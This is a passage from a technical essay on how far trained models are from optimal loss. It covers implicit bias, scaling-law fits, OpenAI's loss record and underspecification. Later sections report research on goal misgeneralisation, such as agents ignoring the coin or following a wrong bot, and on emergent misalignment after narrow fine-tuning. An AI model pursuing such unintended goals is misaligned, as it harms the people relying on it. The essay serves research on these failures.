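where $\hat w$ gives the boundary with the largest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training example. As the weights grow, each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially with its distance from the boundary. Eventually only the nearest examples count, and they push the boundary away from themselves. The process is slow. The loss falls as $1/t$ but the error in the direction only as $1/\log t$, so going from a thousand steps to a million divides the loss by a thousand and the directional error by two.

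Other algorithms approach different boundaries. Adam, a variant of gradient descent, rescales the step for each weight by the recent size of its gradient. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that, when every step uses the whole training set, Adam maximises a margin that depends on the size of the largest weight instead of the ordinary length of the weight vector. Suppose the company has two measurements for each mushroom and two training examples, an edible mushroom at (2, 1) and a poisonous one at (−2, −1). Starting from zero, gradient descent moves the weights along the direction (2, 1), while Adam moves both weights equally, along (1, 1). Both drive the training loss towards zero. For a new mushroom at (−1, 1.5), the weighted sum is negative under gradient descent and positive under Adam, so the first model classifies the mushroom as poisonous and the second classifies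 it as edible.

Minor settings can also change which boundary Adam approaches. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, proved that on some data sets Adam approaches the same boundary as gradient descent if it uses one example per step. Most software also adds a tiny constant, often $10^{-8}$, to prevent division by zero. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, showed that when each step uses all the data, Adam first comes close to the boundary it would approach without the constant. Once the gradients are much smaller than the constant, Adam's steps become proportional to the gradient, and the boundary drifts towards that of gradient descent. In the two-mushroom example, the answer for the new mushroom would change from "edible" to "poisonous" long after both training examples were classified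 correctly. Fan and Szepesvári found that this late change can improve or worsen accuracy on new data, depending on the distribution.

A large margin often helps a classifier generalise. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that standard bounds limit the population error of classifiers with large margins, while other boundaries that fit the same data may generalise badly. But nothing guarantees that the boundary training favours minimises the population objective, so the OSA can fail no matter how far training lowers the empirical loss.

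### Stopping on purpose

Soudry and colleagues also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, for far longer than it took to fit the training set:

| Passes over the data | Training loss | Training error rate | Validation loss | Validation error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

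On the validation photographs, which the algorithm did not train on, the classifier made fewer mistakes after 4,000 passes than after 50, but its log loss more than doubled. The growing weights made it more confident everywhere, including on the photographs it still got wrong. Whether further training brings the model closer to its population objective therefore depends on which loss defines that objective. A developer who stops when validation log loss is lowest would stop much earlier than one who watches the error rate.

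With noisy labels, fitting every example can hurt the error rate too. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* describes a class of problems in which every classifier that fits all $n$ training labels has an excess error rate of at least a constant divided by $\sqrt{\ln n}$. Halving this bound requires raising the number of examples to its fourth power, for instance from a thousand to a trillion. Early stopping avoids the problem with far fewer examples. In the proof, the stopping time depends on the true weights, which developers don't know, so in practice they choose it using a validation set.

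Stopping early has much the same effect as penalising large weights. For convex, smooth losses, the same paper compares gradient descent from zero after $t$ steps of size $\eta$ with the exact solution under a squared penalty of strength $1/(\eta t)$. The angle between the two weight vectors is at most 45 degrees, and their lengths differ by a factor of at most about 3.4. Yet the excess-loss decomposition counts any change due to the penalty as estimation error and any change due to stopping as optimisation error, which is negative if stopping helped. Maier and colleagues also argue for limiting optimisation as a safety measure, but for other reasons.

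Developers of large models usually stop training because they run out of computing budget. The computation required is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of examples processed, so on a fixed budget, doubling the size of the network means halving the number of examples. Bottou and Bousquet found that the number of steps stochastic gradient descent needs to reach a given accuracy hardly depends on the size of the training set. With enough data, the algorithm can reach that accuracy on the whole set before it has seen every example.

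An algorithm that makes a single pass over examples drawn from the population takes noisy steps down the population objective, because the gradient of the loss on each new example is on average the gradient of that objective. The model also cannot lower its loss on an example by seeing it again. Developers often train language models in nearly this way, but the models can still be far from the minimum because the steps are noisy and limited in number.

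### Exploration in reinforcement learning

Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably find an optimal policy. If the developer knows the probabilities of every transition and reward, value iteration can compute the policy without trial and error. It starts with an estimate of the future return from each state, then repeatedly updates it to the expected return of the best action, calculated from the current estimates for the states that may follow. If rewards are discounted by a factor of $\gamma < 1$ per step, each sweep over the states multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 sweeps make that error at least a hundred times smaller.

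Q-learning does not need the probabilities. It keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. After each action, which brings a reward $r$ and leads to a state $s'$, it updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

In 1992 Watkins and Dayan proved that the table converges to the true values with probability 1 if the numbers of states and actions are finite, the rewards are bounded, the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes $\alpha$ for each entry shrink at a suitable rate. A step size of $1/k$ at an entry's $k$-th update works, because the steps add up to infinity but their squares do not. Alex Turner also uses the condition on repeated visits in his argument that trained agents need not pursue reward.

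For the can-collecting robot, the table has only five entries, two for a full battery and three for a low one. The estimates may never be exact, but once every error is less than half the gap between the best action and the next best, choosing the action with the highest entry gives an optimal policy. If the training environment matches the real office, the OSA then holds exactly. Maier and colleagues' remark that suboptimal state–action pairs "must exist" in reinforcement learning is therefore too strong for small problems. It is much more plausible for chess, which has more than $10^{44}$ positions, so no learner can visit them all. In such cases developers replace the table with a neural network, and the convergence proof no longer applies.

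Many modern systems use policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Suppose each morning the robot turns left, where it always finds one can, or right, where it always finds two. It turns right with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$, where $w$ is its only weight. After each morning, the algorithm changes $w$ by the step size times the reward times the derivative of the log probability of the action taken. For a left turn the reward is one can and the derivative is $-p$, so every left turn lowers $w$ and makes the robot more likely to turn left again. A left turn also gives the algorithm no data about the two cans on the right.

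If $p$ starts at 0.5 and the step size is 2, three left turns in a row reduce $p$ to 0.13. The robot goes left on each of the first 10 mornings in 17 per cent of runs, and on each of the first 1,000 in 1.7 per cent. It will eventually try the right turn, because $p$ shrinks only in proportion to one over the number of mornings. A common variant, the natural policy gradient, divides each step by $p(1-p)$ so that learning does not slow down when the policy is nearly certain. With a step size of 0.69, successive left turns then reduce $p$ from 0.5 to 0.2, 0.095 and 0.047. In about a third of runs the robot never turns right, and it collects one can a day however long it trains.

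Most practical algorithms reduce this drift by subtracting an average reward, so $w$ doesn't change when a left turn earns the usual one can. But this doesn't help the robot discover an action it hardly ever tries. If the reward required 20 correct turns in a row, a robot choosing at random would find it about once in a million runs.

### Whether reinforcement learning extends language models

The same difficulty arises when developers train language models on mathematics or programming with automatically checked answers. In a common method, the model writes, say, 16 solutions to each problem, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. If all 16 fail, they have the same score and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average will produce at least one correct solution in only about 1.6 per cent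 of groups.

Researchers disagree about whether this training produces new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. They often measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on one problem from 30 to 95 per cent and lowers it on another from 2 per cent to 0. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 16 to 47.5 per cent. With 256 attempts, however, the original model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained one solves only the first.

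Yue and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew. Wen and colleagues (2025) objected that a model can reach a correct final answer by faulty reasoning, especially with many attempts. When they also required the reasoning to be correct, the trained models kept their advantage at every $k$ tested. Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the starting model had failed at every attempt.

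The dispute is partly about what it means to say a model "could already sample" a solution. Language models normally give every possible token a positive probability, so with unlimited attempts a base model would eventually produce any solution that fits within its length limit. But a solution with a probability of one in a trillion is out of reach in practice, so training that raises the probability to one in ten effectively gives the model a new ability.

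Training can teach a model to solve problems it almost never solves at first by starting with easier ones. If a model succeeds at each of two steps once in 1,000 attempts, it gets both right about once in a million. If it first learns to get each step right 90 per cent of the time, it gets both right 81 per cent of the time. Experiments by Yuan and colleagues (2025) with made-up text functions support this account. They taught a model the individual functions, then used reinforcement learning on combinations of two, and the model went on to solve longer combinations. In December 2025, Zhang, Neubig and Yue found in controlled experiments that reinforcement learning raised pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts, only when the problems were difficult for the model but not yet out of reach.

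*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) analyses a one-layer transformer that must follow a path through a graph and is rewarded only for reaching the correct endpoint. It proves that policy gradient learns a step-by-step method that also works on longer paths if the training data include enough short ones. It also proves that learning becomes infeasible as the share of short paths approaches zero, even though the network can represent the solution.

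## Measurements of how far language models are from the minimum

The theorems leave open how large the excess loss of a real language model is. To estimate it, researchers run scaling experiments. They train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, measure each model's loss on text it did not train on, and fit a formula to the results. The best-known formula is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

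where $L$ is the average cross-entropy loss per token, $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that the researchers fit to the data. The size term $A/N^\alpha$ shrinks as models get larger, and the data term $B/D^\beta$ shrinks as they train on more text. The floor $E$, also known as the irreducible loss, is what would remain with unlimited weights and text.

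If the formula is right, the floor is an estimate of the Bayes optimum's loss, and the other two terms add up to the excess loss. The size term roughly matches the approximation error, because no amount of training text removes it. The data term roughly matches the estimation error.

The match is loose because the optimisation error has no term of its own. In most of these experiments a model trains on each token only once, so more text also means more training steps, and the data term reflects both. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) points out that what a model learns depends on the optimiser and the loss landscape as well as on the network's capacity. The formula also gives large and small models the same data term, whereas estimation error often grows with the size of the hypothesis class, as it did for Rosenberg's decision trees. The floor also includes any error that neither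 size nor data reduces. For example, if every model can use only the last 2,000 tokens, the floor includes the error from missing earlier text.

*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes the basic finding that loss follows a straight line when plotted against model size, data or computing power on logarithmic axes. A floor above zero makes the line gradually level off, so the estimate of $E$ depends on a slight bend in the curve.

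### The Chinchilla fit and its correction

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and about 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They used the results to choose the size of a larger model, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With their published constants, the formula gives Chinchilla a loss of

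$$1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.94$$

Loss is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A loss of 1.94 nats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct next tokens was $e^{-1.94}$, or 14 per cent. At the floor it would be 18 per cent. The estimated excess loss is about 0.25 nats, with a third from the size term and two thirds from the data term.

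Two years later, *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a re-analysis by the research group Epoch AI, found that these constants fit the experiments badly. The researchers did not have the original data, so they recovered the losses of 245 models from the colours of the dots in a chart in the original paper. The poor fit was partly due to Hoffmann and colleagues rounding $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13 per cent too large at 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program had also stopped before reaching the best fit, because they averaged the errors over the models instead of summing them.

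Besiroglu and colleagues left five models out of their main fit. These had trained on very little text for their size and had unusually high losses. The table gives the resulting estimates for Chinchilla, with each entry rounded separately:

| Constants | Floor | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss | Estimated excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 | 0.25 |
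| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 1.92 | 0.23 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 | 0.16 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, with the five models | 1.89 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 2.01 | 0.12 |

The predicted loss changes by only a few hundredths, but the estimated excess loss falls by a third or a half. For a smaller model, with 1 billion weights and 20 billion tokens, the three unrounded fits predict the same loss, 2.53, but their estimates of the excess are 0.84, 0.71 and 0.64. Over the range of the experiments, a low floor with a slowly shrinking data term predicts almost the same losses as a higher floor with a data term that shrinks faster. The chart covers losses from 2.00 to 5.00, so every estimate of the floor is lower than all the losses used to make it.

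Besiroglu and colleagues estimate a floor of 1.82 with a standard error of 0.03, but this error assumes that the formula has the right form. Including five models that were left out of the fit moves the floor by 0.07. The floor may also include errors that look constant because they barely shrink within the tested range, such as those on very rare facts. If so, the true excess loss is larger than estimated.

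Chinchilla's practical advice is better supported than its estimate of the floor. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing the number of weights and the number of tokens in proportion, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found this advice robust. The advice depends only on how the size and data terms trade off against each other. The floor does not affect that calculation, so the quality of the advice is not evidence that the estimate of the floor is right.

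Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, tested how tightly the data constrain such fits. They took four sets of scaling experiments, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and fitted the formula with the standard procedure. They then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well, and extrapolated to 300 times the largest amount of computation in each set. The extreme fits gave estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of this spread came from poor fitting, since the standard procedure's error was between 2 and 180 per cent above the minimum. But on artificial data, the estimates from two fits that were both within 1 per cent of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

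These fits estimate the size of the excess loss but don't test whether it is zero. The formula's size and data terms are positive for every finite model, whatever positive constants one chooses, so using it assumes that the OSA is false. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, halving both terms takes about seven times as many weights and seven times as many tokens, or roughly 50 times the computation.

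### Repeated, rewritten and synthetic text

Training on the same text several times helps to separate a shortage of text from a shortage of training. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a formula in which repeated tokens count for less than new ones. If a model goes through $U$ distinct tokens once and then repeats them $R$ times, the text is worth

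$$D' = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right]$$

new tokens, where $R^*$ is about 15.4. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the distinct text, almost as much as four times as many new tokens. However many passes the model makes, the value never exceeds 16.4 times the distinct text. If the same discount applied to Chinchilla, endless repetition would lower Besiroglu and colleagues' data term from 0.075 to 0.027, and only new text could lower it further. Even this is optimistic, because the formula does not allow for overfitting.

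Developers also remove duplicates from their text, filter pages or have a language model rewrite them. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained more than 2,000 models on 23 data sets to study how these steps affect scaling. Each step changes the distribution the model learns to predict, and so changes the floor. A floor of 1.82 therefore applies to one collection of text, split into tokens in one way, and is not a constant of human language.

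For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, avoided comparing losses. They combined each year's publicly known training methods with each year's public data sets, from 2019 to 2025, and scored the resulting small models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better models and methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. A scaling fit with fixed constants leaves out both kinds of progress.

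One can measure the minimum loss on purely synthetic text directly. Suppose a language model generates text without a hidden prompt. Its own probabilities are the true ones, so it is a Bayes optimum for that text, and its average loss is the minimum. If its loss on new samples is 1.50 and a second model trained on such text has a loss of 1.60, the second model's excess loss is about 0.10, and estimating it requires no extrapolation. No such reference model exists for human text.

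### OpenAI's loss record

Companies rarely publish the losses of their best models, but OpenAI's chief scientist did so in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed loss as a shared measure of progress and a basis for safety limits. The figures are log-perplexities, another name for average cross-entropy loss (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). OpenAI measured them for its base models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. The values are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics (overfeed.news, 2026, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*). These losses correspond to typical probabilities for the next token of 37, 40 and 47 per cent. Chinchilla's much higher loss is not comparable because it was measured on different text.

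*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki's post lists an "unknown floor" among the problems with using loss as a limit. Even with the floor unknown, the record gives a lower bound on the excess loss of the older models. The floor is the same for every model on the same text, so it cancels when one loss is subtracted from another. GPT-4's loss on this code is 0.91 nats and some function achieves 0.76, so GPT-4's excess loss there is at least 0.91 − 0.76 = 0.15 nats. This is better evidence against the OSA than any scaling fit, because it needs no extrapolation. But it gives no bound for the best model in the record until someone trains a better one.

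The bound depends on the measurements being comparable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokeniser has a larger vocabulary, which usually means fewer and longer tokens, and so a higher loss per token. An uncorrected change would probably make the newer models look worse than they are, so the bound should still hold. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

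In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the published losses, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Together, the lines imply a fall of about 0.19 between late 2022 and November 2026, with three fifths of it in the last nine months.

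A single scaling formula would predict the opposite. If weights and tokens grow by the same factor every year, the size and data terms shrink by a constant percentage, so the loss falls less each year. OpenAI must therefore have scaled up faster or improved its methods or data, unless the test is misleading. The pseudonymous forum writer gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for about two years, and applied two years of research and a backlog of computing power within a few months. This fits Mowshowitz's finding that loss differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. If gw is right, the steep decline may soon flatten. Plotting the same losses against training computation, as Raschka would like, would help test this explanation.

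Recent models may also do better on this test because developers train them on more code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, checked how much the choice of text matters, using 19 models whose weights are public. Their losses on code, web pages and miscellaneous text were strongly correlated, so a model that predicts code well usually predicts other text well too. That supports using OpenAI's record to rank models, but it doesn't make 0.15 nats the right figure for GPT-4 on the questions its users ask, which are a different distribution with a different floor. In December 2026, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and that curve also falls over time.

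### Average loss and individual errors

The same average excess loss can come from very different mistakes. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate Chinchilla's excess at 0.16 nats per token. A model would have this excess if, at every position, it gave 15 per cent of its probability to tokens that could not come next. It would have the same excess if it predicted perfectly except at one token in 29, or about once a sentence, where it gave 99 per cent of its probability to wrong tokens and 1 per cent to the only token that could come next.

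The size of the average is also a poor guide to how much the mistakes matter. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss is infinite on any text that contains one, yet it could be extremely capable. Conversely, progress close to the floor can still be valuable. A comment on *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* describes experiments in which generative models that had been adapted to classify inputs kept getting better at classification as their original loss approached its floor.

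Researchers disagree about how well pretraining loss predicts performance on particular tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) note in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that some studies find clear trends, while others find abilities that appear suddenly or tasks on which larger models do worse.

### Objectives after pretraining

Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not measure what later stages of training add. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Ivanov estimated the effect for the 19 public models by using each model's loss and release date to predict its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At a fixed loss, scores rose by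 6.9 points a year, about half the rate at which the best public models improved. The estimate covers only 18 months, and it may not hold for the leading companies' models.

The sudden acceleration in OpenAI's losses does not appear in that index or in another one, the MCI. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR tentatively attributes this mismatch to differences in how well models use additional output tokens.

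A chatbot's excess loss on the objectives it is trained on after pretraining therefore needs a separate estimate. For some of these objectives, the excess loss is easier to estimate than for pretraining because the best possible score has a known limit. If a model earns a reward of 1 for each correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 otherwise, no policy can average more than 1. A model that averages 0.8 on a large, representative set of new problems has an excess loss of about 0.2 at most, and less if no policy can solve some of the problems. When the reward is a second network's prediction of human ratings, developers usually don't know the highest score an answer could get, so they can't bound the excess loss this way.

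## Experiments in which equally good scores hide different behaviour

If a model's loss is near the minimum, no function could do much better on average over the distribution the test data came from. But the loss doesn't show which inputs the model gets wrong or what it does on inputs from other distributions. To find out, researchers have trained several models to the same score and compared them on unusual inputs. They have also built training sets on which two different rules both score perfectly, and checked which rule the model learned.

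### Fifty networks with the same accuracy

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. This is a problem when the models disagree on other data. One of their examples is an epidemic. In its early weeks, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the number of people each infected person infects per day and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate this difference, but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. For example, a disease with $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ and one with $\beta = 0.45$ and $D = 4$ both grow at a rate of 0.2 a day. In the standard epidemic model, 30 per cent of the population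 is infected at the peak of the first disease, compared with 12 per cent for the second.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard neural network for classifying images, on the labelled photographs in ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random parts of training. On ordinary held-out photographs, their accuracy averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average was 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict which copies would do better on the pixelated ones.

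All 50 copies lost more than half of their accuracy, so the choice of seed explains only a small part of the loss. But changing the seed produces only a few of the functions that training could have returned, so the spread between copies is a conservative measure of underspecification.

The medical cases are less dramatic but closer to real use. The researchers fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting weights. The copies' performance varied more on a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test, and the smaller number of test images from that camera did not easily explain the difference. Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar types of camera, but their reliability clearly differed for the new type. Accuracy on one skin type also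 varied among ten copies of a classifier for skin conditions by more than chance would easily explain, though D'Amour and colleagues call that result exploratory.

### Shortcuts

Shortcut learning means relying on a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but that the developer did not want the model to use. D'Amour and colleagues tested whether BERT, a language model from 2018, used gender stereotypes as a shortcut when judging how similar two sentences are. They made 100 versions by fine-tuning each of five pretrained models 20 times on this task. All the versions agreed well with human ratings, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. They then checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these preferences and the real share of women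 in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some versions relied on gender stereotypes far more than others, although their ordinary test scores were nearly the same.

Other shortcuts are part of the best solution to the training problem. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink can reflect information that is missing from the rest of the picture, so the Bayes optimum for the training distribution uses it, and a model closer to that optimum will tend to use it too. On unmarked skin, relying on ink is useless or harmful. With BERT, a developer could train several versions from different seeds and keep one with weak stereotypes, losing little or no ordinary accuracy. Trying more seeds won't fix the skin-cancer classifier, so its developer has to change the data.

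### The coin at the end of the level

A classifier that relies on a shortcut usually just gives wrong answers, but an agent can competently carry out the wrong task. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and nothing else earns reward. In training, the coin was always against the wall at the far right of the level. When it was placed at random instead, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This behaviour was consistent across ten random seeds. The paper calls it goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was rewarded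 for.

The agent missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin did have some influence. Randomising the coin's position in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agents much better at collecting it, and randomising it in more levels helped further.

Langosco and colleagues also replaced the wall at the end with one the agent could walk through. The training method uses a policy that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference to them. The policy moved the agent straight through the wall in all 114 trials. Although both had trained on the same reward, the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, while the policy had learned to move right.

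*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which an agent's competence made the outcome worse. Another team had trained the agent to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, alongside an expert bot that knew the order. The agent learned to follow the bot. When Shah and colleagues substituted a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it and repeatedly incurred penalties, even though its observations included its own score. An agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored about zero.

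In these demonstrations, the researchers chose test conditions to separate the two goals. The results prove that a correct reward doesn't guarantee that a model learns the intended goal, but they don't measure how often training goes wrong in this way.

### How a wrong goal fits inside a small shortfall

In the original CoinRun training, the wrong goal cost nothing at all. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out what happens when it costs a little. Suppose a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. Scale the rewards so that the return in any maze lies between 0 and 1, and let $\alpha$ be the share of training mazes in which going to the corner is a mistake. A mouse that always goes to the corner by the best route loses nothing in the other mazes and at most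 1 in these, so

$$V^*_{\text{train}} - V_{\text{train}}(\text{corner}) \le \alpha$$

where $V$ is the average return and $V^*$ the highest possible average. If training guarantees only a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it may return the corner-seeking policy. With cheese elsewhere in 1 per cent of the training mazes, the shortfall is at most 0.01. If the cheese is never in the corner after deployment, the shortfall can be as large as 1.

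The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, not that it is likely. When the coin was moved away from the end in 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels, an agent that always ran skilfully to the end would have lost at most 2 per cent of the available reward, yet training usually produced agents that went to the coin.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training against an adversary that picks the mazes in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. A corner-seeking mouse would then keep facing mazes with the cheese somewhere else. If the mouse falls at most $\varepsilon$ short in every maze the adversary can pick, its average shortfall on any mixture of those mazes is also at most $\varepsilon$. To use this method, a developer must be able to construct the revealing situations and reward the right behaviour in them. In the group's experiments, agents trained with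 practical versions of the method misgeneralised less than agents trained on randomly drawn mazes, but still sometimes failed.

### What language models learn from ambiguous examples

Developers of language models face a similar ambiguity, because their examples of good behaviour often fit more than one motive. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, built an artificial case. Their models assigned crews to trading voyages. A model could follow a charter, which ranks crews by qualifications and by how recently they had work, or it could pick the cheapest crew. The researchers first continued the pretraining of a model with 110 billion weights, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens of documents describing dispatchers who followed one of these rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both rules select the same crew. Finally, they tested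 it on cases where the rules conflict:

| Rule in the earlier documents | Followed that rule after fully ambiguous examples | Followed it when 2% of examples favoured the other rule |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Cheapest crew | 92% | 46% |

Both rules fit the ambiguous examples perfectly, so it was the earlier documents that determined which one the model used. Yet replacing just 164 of the examples was enough to overturn the documents' effect. Ordinary conversation would not have revealed the change, because charter-trained models that chose the charter crew 90 per cent of the time endorsed the charter about as often when asked as those that chose that crew 13 per cent of the time. The experiment was set in an invented world, and Baines and colleagues ran most conditions with only one seed.

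Experiments with small maze-running agents also suggest that earlier training matters. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours, most of them on one target and then another. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. When they fitted a single score to each object for each agent, the difference between two scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 90 per cent of pairs left out of the fit. Preferences from the first stage survived the second, and reversing the order of two targets that shared a feature could change the final preferences considerably. In both this study and one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the training rewards did not determine whether agents should go by shape or colour. Brown and Young's agents tended to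 go by shape more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent, trained to find a yellow line, usually preferred a yellow gem to a red line.

### Training that selects between ready-made behaviours

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, show that training a model to do better on one set of questions can make it fail on a set that differs only in its label. They fine-tuned a model with 1 billion weights to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the opposite. The model learned to play each about half the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy on A rose from 40 to 63 per cent, while accuracy on B fell from 40 per cent to zero.

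A simple model explains the result. Treat the network as a mixture in which behaviour $i$ has weight $w_i$ and average training reward $r_i$, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward of the whole mixture. If the weights come from adjustable scores $\eta_i$ through the softmax function, which turns scores into shares that sum to 1, gradient ascent changes the scores according to

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

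Alice earns more than the average on A, so Alice's score rises and Bob's falls. What either would do on B does not affect these changes. If two behaviours tie for the highest reward, the one that starts with more weight gains weight faster, because $w_i$ multiplies the change. Training can therefore strengthen a preference between two behaviours that it rewards equally.

The researchers put the two characters into the model on purpose, so the experiment shows that such failures can happen but gives no estimate of how common they are. They acknowledge that natural failures may look quite different.

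In some settings, the training loss does predict behaviour on other inputs. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied models that start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on narrow data such as insecure code or risky financial advice. In most cases, the lower the loss on the narrow data, the more harmful the model's other answers. They then fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on the financial advice, using different learning-rate schedules, and found no run that matched another's low loss but behaved clearly better. However, they changed only the schedule, so the runs may all have reached much the same solution.

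### Larger models and more varied data

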